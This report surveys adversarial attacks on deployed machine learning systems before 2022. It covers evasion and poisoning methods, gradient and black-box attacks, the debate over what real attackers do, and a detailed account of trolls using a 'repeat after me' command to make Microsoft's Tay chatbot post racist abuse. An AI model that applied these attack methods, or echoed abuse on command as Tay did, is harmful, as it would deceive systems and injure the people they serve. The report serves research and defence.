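# Adversarial attacks on deployed machine learning systems before 2022

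## What counts as an attack on a deployed machine learning system

An adversarial attack on machine learning is a deliberate attempt to get a wrong or distorted result from a system that learned its behaviour from data. Spammers attack mail filters to get their messages delivered, fraudsters attack face checks, and trolls have attacked chatbots out of mischief. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early instances to work from 1988 and to two papers from 2004, which showed that altered messages could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two teams independently found a general method for computing such alterations against neural networks, the layered models behind modern image and speech recognition.

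A deployed system is a machine learning product or service that the public or customers use. Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns models that exist only for an experiment.

### From an input to a decision

A common target is the classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". It turns each input into numbers, called features, and combines them into a score. The system then compares the score with a threshold its operator chose.

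Take an invented mail filter of the simplest kind, a linear one. It counts the words in a message, multiplies each count by a weight and adds everything up:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs and $w_i$ is its weight, which is set by training on messages labelled by people. If "free" has a weight of 0.9, "pills" has a weight of 1.2, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 1.0, a message with both words scores 2.1 and is blocked. A message with only "free" scores 0.9 and arrives. A threshold of 0.8 would block that message too, even if it came from an honest shop offering a free gift, so the operator always trades missed spam against lost honest mail. The attacker has an easier job, because a message only has to score no higher than the threshold to get through.

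Commercial systems are more complicated, though the core is similar. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a company's site to steal from its customers) that combines the outputs of several image classifiers into a single confidence score. The system uses this score to block or allow pages automatically, and sends the pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. The model is only one component, with preprocessing before it and further rules after it. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, a network intrusion detector may send traffic that matches a known attack signature to a separate path without machine learning.

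### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The deliberately altered input is called an adversarial example. In the image literature, the change is often too small for a person to see, but it doesn't have to be. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Craft Adversarial Data* notes that whether a person can perceive the change may not matter, depending on the effect the attacker wants. A spammer, for example, needs the recipient to understand the message, but the attack can still work if the recipient notices a strange spelling.

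Poisoning means feeding a system false data to distort what it learns or ranks. Suppose the invented filter retrains every night on users' reports, and a spammer controls a thousand accounts that mark pill adverts as legitimate. If the false reports lower the weight of "pills" from 1.2 to zero, the original message scores 0.9 with no change to its text. Attackers can also use poisoning to make a filter useless. In a 2008 attack that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block more legitimate messages.

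NIST limits the term "poisoning" to attacks on training, which is too narrow for products that rank things. When a shop sorts its goods by average rating, a batch of fake reviews distorts the ranking even if the shop retrains nothing. This report uses "poisoning" for both kinds of attack.

### What the attacker knows and can see

A white-box attacker has inside knowledge of the model, which in NIST's definition includes the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of this but may have query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the results. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere in between.

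Researchers use the labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" loosely. Apruzzese and colleagues compared the definitions in published papers. In one, a "black-box" attacker has no data for building a substitute model, while in another the "black-box" attacker starts with models already trained for the same task. One paper's "gray-box" attacker knew about as much as another paper's "white-box" attacker. They recommend dropping these terms and stating which components of the system the attacker knows. For real incidents, it is more useful to ask whether the attacker had the model's weights, its scores, only its final decisions, or no feedback at all.

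An attacker learns much more from scores than from verdicts. In the mail filter example, adding one word with a weight of −0.6 lowers the message's score from 2.1 to 1.5. An attacker who sees the score learns that the word helped, but one who sees only "blocked" learns nothing, because both scores are above the threshold, and would have to find two such words at once. Some attacks do work from verdicts alone. One method starts from an input that already passes and moves in small steps along the boundary between "pass" and "block" towards the input the attacker wants. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

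Many products do not show an attacker the model's decision. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer must get past several layers of defence and usually cannot tell which of them caught the post. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, set a puzzle to check that the user is human, or take no immediate action, and it can respond differently to the same input at different times.

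Full knowledge of a system, however, does not make attacking it effortless. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui et al., 2020) describes a team with complete access to deployed systems that had millions of users, including every software component and model parameter. Even with this access, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

### Gradients, surrogates and transfer

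A gradient is a list of numbers, one per feature, each giving how fast the output changes when that feature changes. For the linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, since one extra occurrence of word $i$ always changes the score by $w_i$. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so an attacker has to compute the gradient again for each input, which requires the model's internals.

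Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the update rule of a standard gradient attack, projected gradient descent:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\right], \qquad g_k = \nabla L(x_k, y)$$

$x_k$ is the picture after $k$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss $L$, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label $y$. At each step the attacker changes every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The clipping operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ then keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so the picture still looks the same.

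An ordinary image classifier correctly classified about 93.07% of unaltered test pictures. The gradient attack cut its accuracy to 2.25% while changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A black-box search under the same limit cut it to 42.67%. In a separate run of 100 trials, the gradient attack needed about 7 queries on average to find its first misclassified picture, and the black-box search needed about 63. These are laboratory figures for a model that answered every query and had no monitoring.

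An attacker who can't see a model's internals can build a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and attacks first, hoping the result also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's answers to their queries, while others train it on similar data without querying the target. Eykholt and colleagues recount that researchers at Silent Break Security used the query method against the email security company Proofpoint because Proofpoint was putting its model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned.

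An attack that works on a substitute model may not transfer to the deployed one. A spammer might train a filter on a public collection of mail and find that "meeting" has a weight of −0.6. If the word's weight in the deployed filter is −0.1, adding it twice lowers the pill message's score only to 1.9, and the filter still blocks the message.

### Four classes of method

Two spammers now want to get the pill message through the original filter. One has the filter's weights and adds two harmless words whose weights are the most negative, −0.6 each, which lowers the score from 2.1 to 0.9. The other knows nothing about the filter and writes "p1lls". The filter has no weight for that string, so the 1.2 is no longer added and the score is again 0.9, low enough for both messages to get through.

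The spammer with the weights carried out a gradient attack, which uses a model's internals to compute which small input changes move the output most. This is very easy in a linear model, because it only requires reading the list of weights. "P1lls" is a simple trick, a change that someone finds by guesswork or folk knowledge without studying the model.

Two more classes lie between them. An informed trick is a change that the attacker chooses after studying how the product works, without using an optimization algorithm. A spammer who read in the vendor's documentation that the filter looks up whole words in a fixed list, and wrote "p1lls" for that reason, would belong here, even though the message is the same as the guesser's. Black-box optimization is an automated search that improves an input using only the system's outputs. An example is a program that tries a thousand harmless words one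 at a time and keeps those that lower the score. It could find the same two words as the spammer who had the weights.

So the finished message is poor evidence of how it was made. Someone might also have pasted in those two friendly words on a hunch. Apruzzese and colleagues met this problem when they examined real phishing pages, and they concede that only asking the attacker would make them completely certain how a page was produced. Classifying an incident requires evidence about the process, such as the attacker's account or the tools and access involved.

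MITRE's catalogue has a similar scheme. *White-Box Optimization* is close to the gradient attack and requires full access to the target model. *Black-Box Optimization* matches the automated search. MITRE describes it as generally less effective and as needing more queries, which may pass through an interface the victim is monitoring, but it requires much less access. *Manual Modification* covers both trial and error and changes based on knowledge of the model. Splitting that category into simple and informed tricks makes sense because there is a dispute over whether real attackers use anything beyond simple tactics. MITRE also lists transfer as a separate technique, whereas the fourfold scheme classifies an attack on a surrogate by the method used on the surrogate.

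The same classes apply to poisoning. A crowd that posts fake reviews is using a simple trick, while some poisoning attacks in the research literature use optimization to find the most damaging training examples, which may require white-box access to the model and its data.

### Who attacked, and which part of the system

A malicious attacker is someone who attacked a deployed system for gain, influence or mischief. A research demonstration is an attack on a real product by researchers to show that it can be done. It establishes that a weakness exists but gives little evidence of whether criminals found the weakness or would have bothered to exploit it. NIST, for example, lists successful evasions of commercial malware detectors and of Proofpoint's email protection, but notes that they were researchers' demonstrations and did not result in attacks in the wild.

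MITRE now grades its techniques by where they have been used. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that visitors to the catalogue can now filter by this grade. The grade applies to the technique, not the incident, so a research team's demonstration is still a demonstration even if criminals have already used the same technique elsewhere.

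Whether an incident counts also depends on which part of the system failed. NIST leaves attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to traditional cybersecurity. In one example, which Eykholt and colleagues take from MITRE's catalogue, a misconfigured server publicly exposed the source code and credentials of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. An intruder could have used them to prepare an attack on the model, but the leak itself did not fool the model.

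Other cases are borderline. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the weak point was often the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the later models processed data they had not been trained to handle. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the preprocessing step, in which shrinking a picture to the model's input size turned it into a picture of something else. The model labelled the shrunken picture correctly, but the system mislabelled the original. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used a modified phone to bypass its camera and send deepfake images (synthetic likenesses of real people) directly to a face check. Tampering with the phone is ordinary hacking, but the fraud also required the face check to accept a false face.

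A workable rule is to count an incident as an attack if false or altered input led the machine learning system to a wrong judgement or a distorted ranking, regardless of which component was at fault. Stealing files or passwords does not count on its own.

### Which cases belong to the record

This report covers attacks up to the end of 2021. It includes a case if the target was in real use and readers can check a public account of the attack, such as a company's statement, a court document or the researchers' own write-up. It excludes rumours of successful attacks and experiments on models that a laboratory built for itself. It cites later publications where they re-examine the earlier attacks or the argument about them. For instance, Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages from July 2022, which are relevant to the argument about attackers' methods but too recent to be included as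 cases.

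## Three views of how real attackers work

Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper to a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The opening talk presented a survey of practitioners, whose typical response to defences against adversarial attacks was "Why do so?" Attendees from industry then repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess."

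Some researchers resist this conclusion because optimized attacks have worked on products that people can buy. Others largely accept it but think the argument pays too much attention to the model, when the software and procedures around it offer easier ways in and easier defences. Individual researchers don't always fit just one of these positions. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, but had already argued in 2021 that ordinary access controls mattered most. Ivan Evtimov helped design stickers that made models misread road signs, and later wrote that cruder attacks were more likely.

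### Attackers guess

Apruzzese and colleagues claim that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that companies can reasonably prioritize more common threats. They rely on incident reports, a sample of real phishing pages, and the economic argument that nobody uses a sophisticated method when a simple one works.

They also argue that research has drifted from practice. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% tested on images, and one in five experimented on a real machine learning system. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Such studies can show that image classifiers are fragile, but they are weak evidence about what fraudsters do.

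The word "guess" makes these attackers sound less skilled than the claim requires. In a published exchange with their reviewers, Apruzzese and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who is an expert in the general field, such as web pages, but who may know nothing about the particular system. Such an attacker guesses well, so a clever evasion is consistent with their claim, which allows for informed tricks as well as simple ones.

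The claim is especially plausible for network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that an outsider can't see such a detector's gradients and that the detector isn't built to answer outsiders' queries. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker can't adjust each number freely, as with pixels in an image. The paper favours blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack. Its only source on whether any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a detector is Apruzzese's earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of this.

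Apruzzese and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". Proof would require forensic methods that trace a bad input back to the procedure that produced it, and they call for more work on these. For now they rely on the economic argument, which is probably right about most attackers most of the time. It is less convincing for an attacker with unusual resources, or for a target on which the simple methods have stopped working.

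### Optimized attacks are a practical danger

The opposing argument starts from the security engineering rule that a defence should be judged by the worst attacker it might face. Attackers change their methods and secrets leak, so a product's security shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied this rule to research defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They argued that defenders have to prepare for future attacks as well as existing ones. Some defences looked strong only because they disrupted the gradient calculation that guides the standard attack. The researchers found ways around this and got past seven of the nine defences they examined, all of which a leading conference had accepted that year. A company could make the same mistake, since its product may have survived so far only because nobody has tried the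 right attack.

The practical advice is to have friendly researchers attack first. Biggio and Roli, whom Apruzzese and colleagues cite, recommend that designers model the attacker, simulate the attack, and build a countermeasure if the effect would be serious. Researchers at McAfee and at Tencent's Keen Security Lab tested attacks on Tesla and Mobileye driver assistance. A successful attack of this kind reveals a weakness in a product people already use and gives the manufacturer a chance to fix it before a criminal finds it.

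In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a set of slides from his time at Google, Carlini urges his colleagues to attack real systems. He rates attacks on whether they involve new ideas, hit a real system and have a realistic threat model, meaning sensible assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do. He judges that attacks on ad blocking meet all three criteria. He also proposes content filters as targets. There, the attacker has few queries and doesn't know the network's architecture or how the product processes images before they reach the network. Malware detectors may allow almost no queries, and the usual mathematical limits on the size of a change to the input no longer matter.

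Carlini says he attacks real systems because they expose the limitations of current tools. This is a good reason for researchers to attack products, whether or not criminals do.

Battista Biggio defended a modest version of the position in a July 2022 Twitter exchange with staff of the security company Sophos, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He tended to agree that adversarial examples needn't be a security company's first concern, but argued that an automated search over legitimate modifications to a program file could still find blind spots in a complex product, and that defending against such attacks makes them harder to carry out. Konstantin Berlin, Sophos's head of AI, asked why anyone should prioritize these attacks when so many more common ones already got through. Biggio replied that he had never aimed to bypass a complete antivirus pipeline, only to show that some ways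 of building the model were much less secure than others. Showing that optimized attacks endanger customers therefore requires testing them against complete products.

### The model is often the wrong place to look

Evtimov and colleagues concluded from their tests of deployed systems that unsophisticated attacks are currently more probable than adversarial examples and "just as hard to defend against". A model that resists tiny pixel changes may still accept a completely different image, and an attacker who can send pixels straight to a cloud service can simply replace the image.

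Their remedy is based on the work factor, an idea from older security research. Since nobody can make a system perfectly secure, the designer should look for small defensive efforts that add a lot of work for the attacker. Several of their suggestions leave the model unchanged. A system can stop responding after several wrong inputs, which deprives an automated search of feedback. With video, it can check whether predictions change erratically between frames, because the physical adversarial objects in their experiments fooled the model in some frames and failed in others. They also found it quicker to update defences around the model than to replace the model, because other software often depends on the model's outputs.

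Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise object that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them inside larger pipelines. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew on an exercise by a Microsoft red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, and reported that access control and permissions remained the most significant protection for systems that rely on machine learning.

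Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this position into advice for companies. They ask when it pays to use a robust model, one that its makers have trained to resist adversarial examples. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company has to weigh those mistakes against the attacks it avoids. The two choices cost the same when

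$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = (1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\right]$$

Here $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The left side assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The right side assumes that the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs.

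If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z = pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of its inputs, the robust version is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, staying above 94.05%. Training makes the robust version even harder to justify, since by their account it can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

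But this result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues note that a loan obtained by fraud may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary bad loan. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation allows the robust model to lose about 8.7 points, and at a hundred times it allows about 48. So the formula supports their advice only for companies that face rare attacks or attacks that cost them little.

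They also argue that anyone capable of a white-box attack probably has an easier option. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to make a model misdiagnose cancer could change the patient's record instead. They suggest cheaper barriers, such as requiring a credit card at sign-up, retraining the model every quarter so that a prepared attack becomes outdated, or adding digital signatures to training data so that later tampering can be detected. They make an exception for models that customers can take apart, as with antivirus software, and for cases where an earlier break-in has exposed the model or its data.

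Their treatment of poisoning is less persuasive. They rate it as unrealistic for the average company, but their review of cases can't show how rare it was, because it leaves out attacks that relied on human effort alone. One of these was the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users manipulated into posting racist messages. Tay fits their larger point, because they think human review of the incoming data and the model updates would have greatly reduced the risk.

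### Four questions that divide them

Did attackers with something to gain optimize their inputs? In their paper's title, Apruzzese and colleagues deny only that attackers computed gradients, so attackers could still have used black-box optimization. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point in reply. A real adversary might run such a search by fuzzing, which the paper assumes would resemble its own gradient attack, except that it would pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. Good evidence of optimization would be a search program seized by police, testimony in court, or server logs with thousands of similar queries that gradually approach a successful one. Attackers' own accounts of trial and error, or forum posts that pass a trick along, would suggest guessing instead. One proven case would refute the claim that attackers never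 optimize, but the more sensible claim is that they rarely do, and refuting that would take many more cases.

The strongest evidence that optimized attacks work on shipped products comes from demonstrations in which researchers attack an unmodified product, have only the access that a customer or stranger would have, and make the whole system go wrong. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. How much the lower rate limits an attacker depends on whether the target allows retries. A spammer who can retry freely, with an independent 33% chance each time, has about a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts, while someone who gets a single try at a face check has only a 33% chance. Failed attacks on complete products would support those who emphasize the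 surrounding system, particularly if the attack beat the model but another component stopped it.

The lack of known cases is strong evidence against such attacks only if victims usually detect them and talk about them. If criminals carried out 100 optimized attacks and each had a 1% chance of reaching the public record, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none of them. If each had a 10% chance, seeing none would be almost impossible. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that he and Biggio were talking past each other, since companies worry about attacks at scale while many research papers describe a subtle attacker. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against mass campaigns than against careful attacks on a single target.

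Researchers could find out by sending optimized inputs to a company, with its management's permission but without warning its analysts, and counting how many the analysts catch. Wider reporting would also help, and Evtimov and colleagues propose a shared database of machine learning failures, modelled on the CVE list of known flaws in conventional software.

All sides can agree that attackers preferred simple methods partly because they were easier, and still disagree about how long that will last. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner expected a quick change, predicting that 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its standard security and its models' ordinary performance, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest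 way in. They already advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to take robustness seriously.

The most useful evidence on how effort affects attackers' choice of method would come from what they did after a company blocked a simple trick. If they returned with an automated search, the ease of guessing had protected the model from such searches only temporarily. If they returned with another simple trick, optimization was still not worth the effort. If a new login rule or a human reviewer stopped them for good, the company had no need to fix the model.

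## Coordinated abuse of chatbots that learned from users

The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the best-known attack on a deployed machine learning system before 2022, though Raff and colleagues left it out of their review of cases. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a 19-year-old American. The company took it offline within a day because it was posting racist abuse.

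The usual explanation for Tay's behavior is poisoning. MITRE ATLAS classifies the case as poisoning and says that users skewed Tay's dataset with racist language, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent people. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives much the same account. There is good evidence that users got Tay to post what they wanted, but much weaker evidence that they changed what it had learned, and an investigator who looked for such changes found none.

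### From launch to shutdown

Tay sent its first tweet at 8:14 am, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*. At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking mainstream targets. The thread drew 315 replies, and posters shared screenshots of their conversations with the bot.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, went through these threads on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). For the first several hours he saw people trolling more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how Tay worked. Then a Twitter user discovered by accident that if someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever that person sent next. Thomas puts the discovery at about 16:50 and the first instructions on /pol/, with a demonstration, at 16:55. His times are probably Pacific, since he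 puts the first thread at 11:00, which would mean the trick reached the board at about 7:55 pm Eastern.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* includes an exchange that shows why the "repeat after me" command mattered. When a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues. The user then switched to the command, which was behind many of the worst tweets. Another feature circled a face in a photo and captioned it, so people sent in pictures of Hitler. Others saw the results and joined in, including users of the message board 8chan.

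Microsoft's staff seem to have been adjusting Tay during the abuse. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes a sustained effort to make Tay support Gamergate, an online movement notorious for harassing women in video games. Tay at first gave one user a vaguely approving answer. Later it sent several people nearly identical replies condemning the movement, which appear to have been prepared.

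Microsoft's chatbot Tay was online for about 16 hours before it posted a good-night message just past midnight and stopped. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in that time, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole in less than a day* (2016). That is around 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they were posted. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of them.

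On 25 March Peter Lee, vice-president of Microsoft Research, apologized and promised to keep Tay offline until the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later the account came back and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, repeatedly telling users they were too fast and should take a rest. Thomas's blog carried speculation about a hack, but Microsoft said it had reactivated the account by mistake.

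### Tweets that users dictated

Thomas originally believed the poisoning story and wrote that the text users dictated had entered Tay's language system and could be used in later conversations. He then searched for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text only in direct response to the command, and the trolls then retweeted it or shared screenshots.

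Davi Ottenheimer, the security blogger whose research had led Thomas to the command, goes further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation", but he gives no count and describes the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample. His advice to ask for the whole thread when shown an offensive Tay tweet is still sound, because a screenshot of the reply alone leaves out the command.

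Journalists who looked at the tweets were more cautious. The Verge concluded that "many" of the nastiest ones were copies of what users had written, and Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) says the same of "some — but not all" of the offensive comments. None of these accounts breaks down the 96,000 tweets by cause, and Microsoft's deletions make that harder to do now.

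The origin of the command is also unclear. Thomas guessed that developers had left it in from an early stage of the work. His follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), traces it to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that runs on hand-written rules, but his own test doesn't fit this very well. When he typed "repeat after me" into a public copy of ALICE, it returned three dots, and a rule file he found online answered the phrase with a refusal to play word games. Only a different phrase, "repeat this", produced an echo. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. BuzzFeed News treats the command as one of several games that Microsoft built in, which seems at least as likely. It is harder to believe that Tay learned to do this, given how reliably the command worked for different people.

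If the command was a fixed rule, dictation isn't poisoning, because copying a user's sentence on request requires no learning. It is closer to evasion, since Tay had some safeguards against offensive subjects and users found a wording that got around them. The human review that Raff and colleagues had in mind would not have stopped the dictated tweets.

### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay also made some offensive replies without the "repeat after me" command. Almost every account quotes its answer to a question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas recovered the thread from Google's cache and found no such command before the reply. The Verge found that Tay had both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, in words nobody had asked it to repeat. When a reporter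 for MIT Technology Review mentioned two pop singers in a tweet, Tay replied with a remark about one of them and rape.

The trolls may have taught Tay to talk like this, but its replies could also have come about in other ways. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, reasons that Tay's makers had programmed it to learn from its interactions, so it must have drawn on racist remarks when it answered other people.

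Sometimes the user supplied the offensive part. The approving Gamergate answer was "i think i do", which is offensive only as a reply to the user's message. Ethics Unwrapped recounts another case, in which a troll told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon tweeted the claim itself. DW's *A racist machine* quotes what looks like the same tweet, which begins with "Okay", as if Tay were agreeing with the message it had just received. A bot that borrows heavily from the current conversation could do this with no lasting change to its model.

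Tay's original training data is another possible source of these replies. Microsoft said only that it had used "relevant public data", which it had cleaned and filtered, and material from comedians. Public text contains both praise and insults for Jenner, so a bot trained on it could produce either. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like a stock sentence pattern that Tay had filled with loosely associated words. He pointed out that the same pattern could have produced a sentence about someone learning religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity, which readers would probably not have objected to. Tay could have made this kind of mistake before any trolls interacted with it.

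It is also somewhat unclear what kind of learning Microsoft had advertised. Before the release, the Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. Tay's website said the purpose was to make the experience "more personalized for you". If Tay mainly adapted to each user separately, a troll could spoil only his own conversations. To poison Tay for everyone, the trolls' messages had to change a model or a store of replies that all users shared, within 16 hours.

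Good evidence that Tay learned from trolls would be a distinctive phrase that a troll typed and Tay later used with a stranger. Another developer had similar evidence about a much smaller bot. In a Hacker News comment quoted by Thomas, the developer says that the bot became casually racist a day or two after going live, and that the logs showed one particularly vitriolic person was the source. Months later the bot had improved, but it still occasionally made racist remarks. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* gives an earlier example, the 2014 game *Bot or Not?*, whose bot learned from past conversations and began to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Users can therefore poison a learning chatbot, but Microsoft hasn't published the logs that could show whether they did so with Tay.

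### Lee Luda and the training data

A later case from South Korea shows that a chatbot can behave badly because of the data it started with. The Seoul company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later. Users had shared tips on forums for drawing Luda into sexual conversations, and the chatbot had made hostile remarks about groups including lesbians and disabled people.

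Unlike Tay, Luda chose its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in private messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission described this arrangement in April 2021, when it fined Scatter Lab for misusing the messages. Users could goad Luda into an offensive reply, but someone else had already written the sentence it used. The commission's case was about privacy and didn't trace individual replies, so it doesn't establish how many of Luda's offensive replies required any goading.

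Luda is a good reason to be careful about explaining the replies that users did not dictate to Tay. If those replies arose in the same way as Luda's, trolls have been blamed for faults that were already in the product when Microsoft released it.

### What Microsoft explained

Microsoft's statements don't establish whether Tay learned the abuse from users or repeated it on command. In a statement emailed to reporters on 24 March, Microsoft said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how people were interacting with it. In another, quoted by DW, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The first suggests that Tay had learned from the abuse, but the second is equally consistent with users exploiting the repeat command.

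In his apology, Lee called the episode "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. The Washington Post and PCWorld both noted that he didn't say what the oversight was or how the attack worked. Microsoft also declined to discuss the details of Tay's algorithm for NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticized the company for identifying the training material only as "public data".

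The abuse may not even have been coordinated. Walker thought Microsoft had mistaken a spontaneous pile-on for a plot. The threads Thomas describes gave people a shared target and later a shared method, which is some organization, but much less than the word "attack" suggests.

Microsoft hoped Tay would repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which about 40 million people were using. According to BuzzFeed News, the company had never seen anything like the Tay episode with XiaoIce or with a similar bot in Japan. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, pointed to XiaoIce's very different environment, and New America mentions China's tighter restrictions on speech. These factors may well explain the contrast, but the two bots also differed in language and audience, and perhaps in design, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. XiaoIce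 does show that a broadly similar chatbot could serve tens of millions of people without such an episode, which may help explain why Microsoft was unprepared for one.

Tay's successor Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious topics. If a user kept pressing, it left the conversation. This was a sensible precaution whether users had dictated Tay's offensive messages, provoked them or poisoned the data it learned from, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft thought had gone wrong.

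### What the attackers needed

There is no sign that anyone who attacked Tay optimized an input. One person found the command by accident, another posted instructions, and after that anybody could use it by typing three words. The attackers used ordinary accounts, without the model's weights, its scores or a surrogate model. The bot answered in public within moments and let them try again for free.

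One account was enough to dictate a tweet to Tay. A crowd helped find the command that made this possible, because hundreds of people experimenting with a product will try many things, even without a program choosing each attempt. The crowd also helped produce so many offensive tweets that Microsoft had to withdraw Tay. Poisoning the data Tay learned from would probably have depended far more on having many users. One vitriolic user could spoil a hobbyist's bot, but that person's messages would have been a tiny share of what Tay received in a day. Fake engagement on systems that rank things by popularity also works mainly through volume.

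## Manipulation of recommendations, trending lists and review rankings

Online shops, video sites and social networks decide what people see first. They cannot measure quality or interest directly, so they use signals such as clicks, follows, purchases, ratings and posts. A shop may move a kettle up the page if many people who search for "kettle" buy it, and a social network may list a phrase as a trend if thousands of people suddenly post it.

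An attacker can produce these signals without the interest that normally goes with them. Suppose an invented shop sorts its kettles by average rating, and one kettle has 40 reviews with an average of 4.0 stars. Twenty fake five-star reviews raise the average to

$$\frac{40 \times 4.0 + 20 \times 5.0}{60} \approx 4.33$$

Twenty fake five-star reviews would raise the average rating of a kettle with 4,000 reviews from 4.0 to only about 4.005, so fake signals have the most effect where there are few real ones. Once a kettle with few reviews moves up the rankings, more people see it and some buy it. Those genuine purchases may push it up further.

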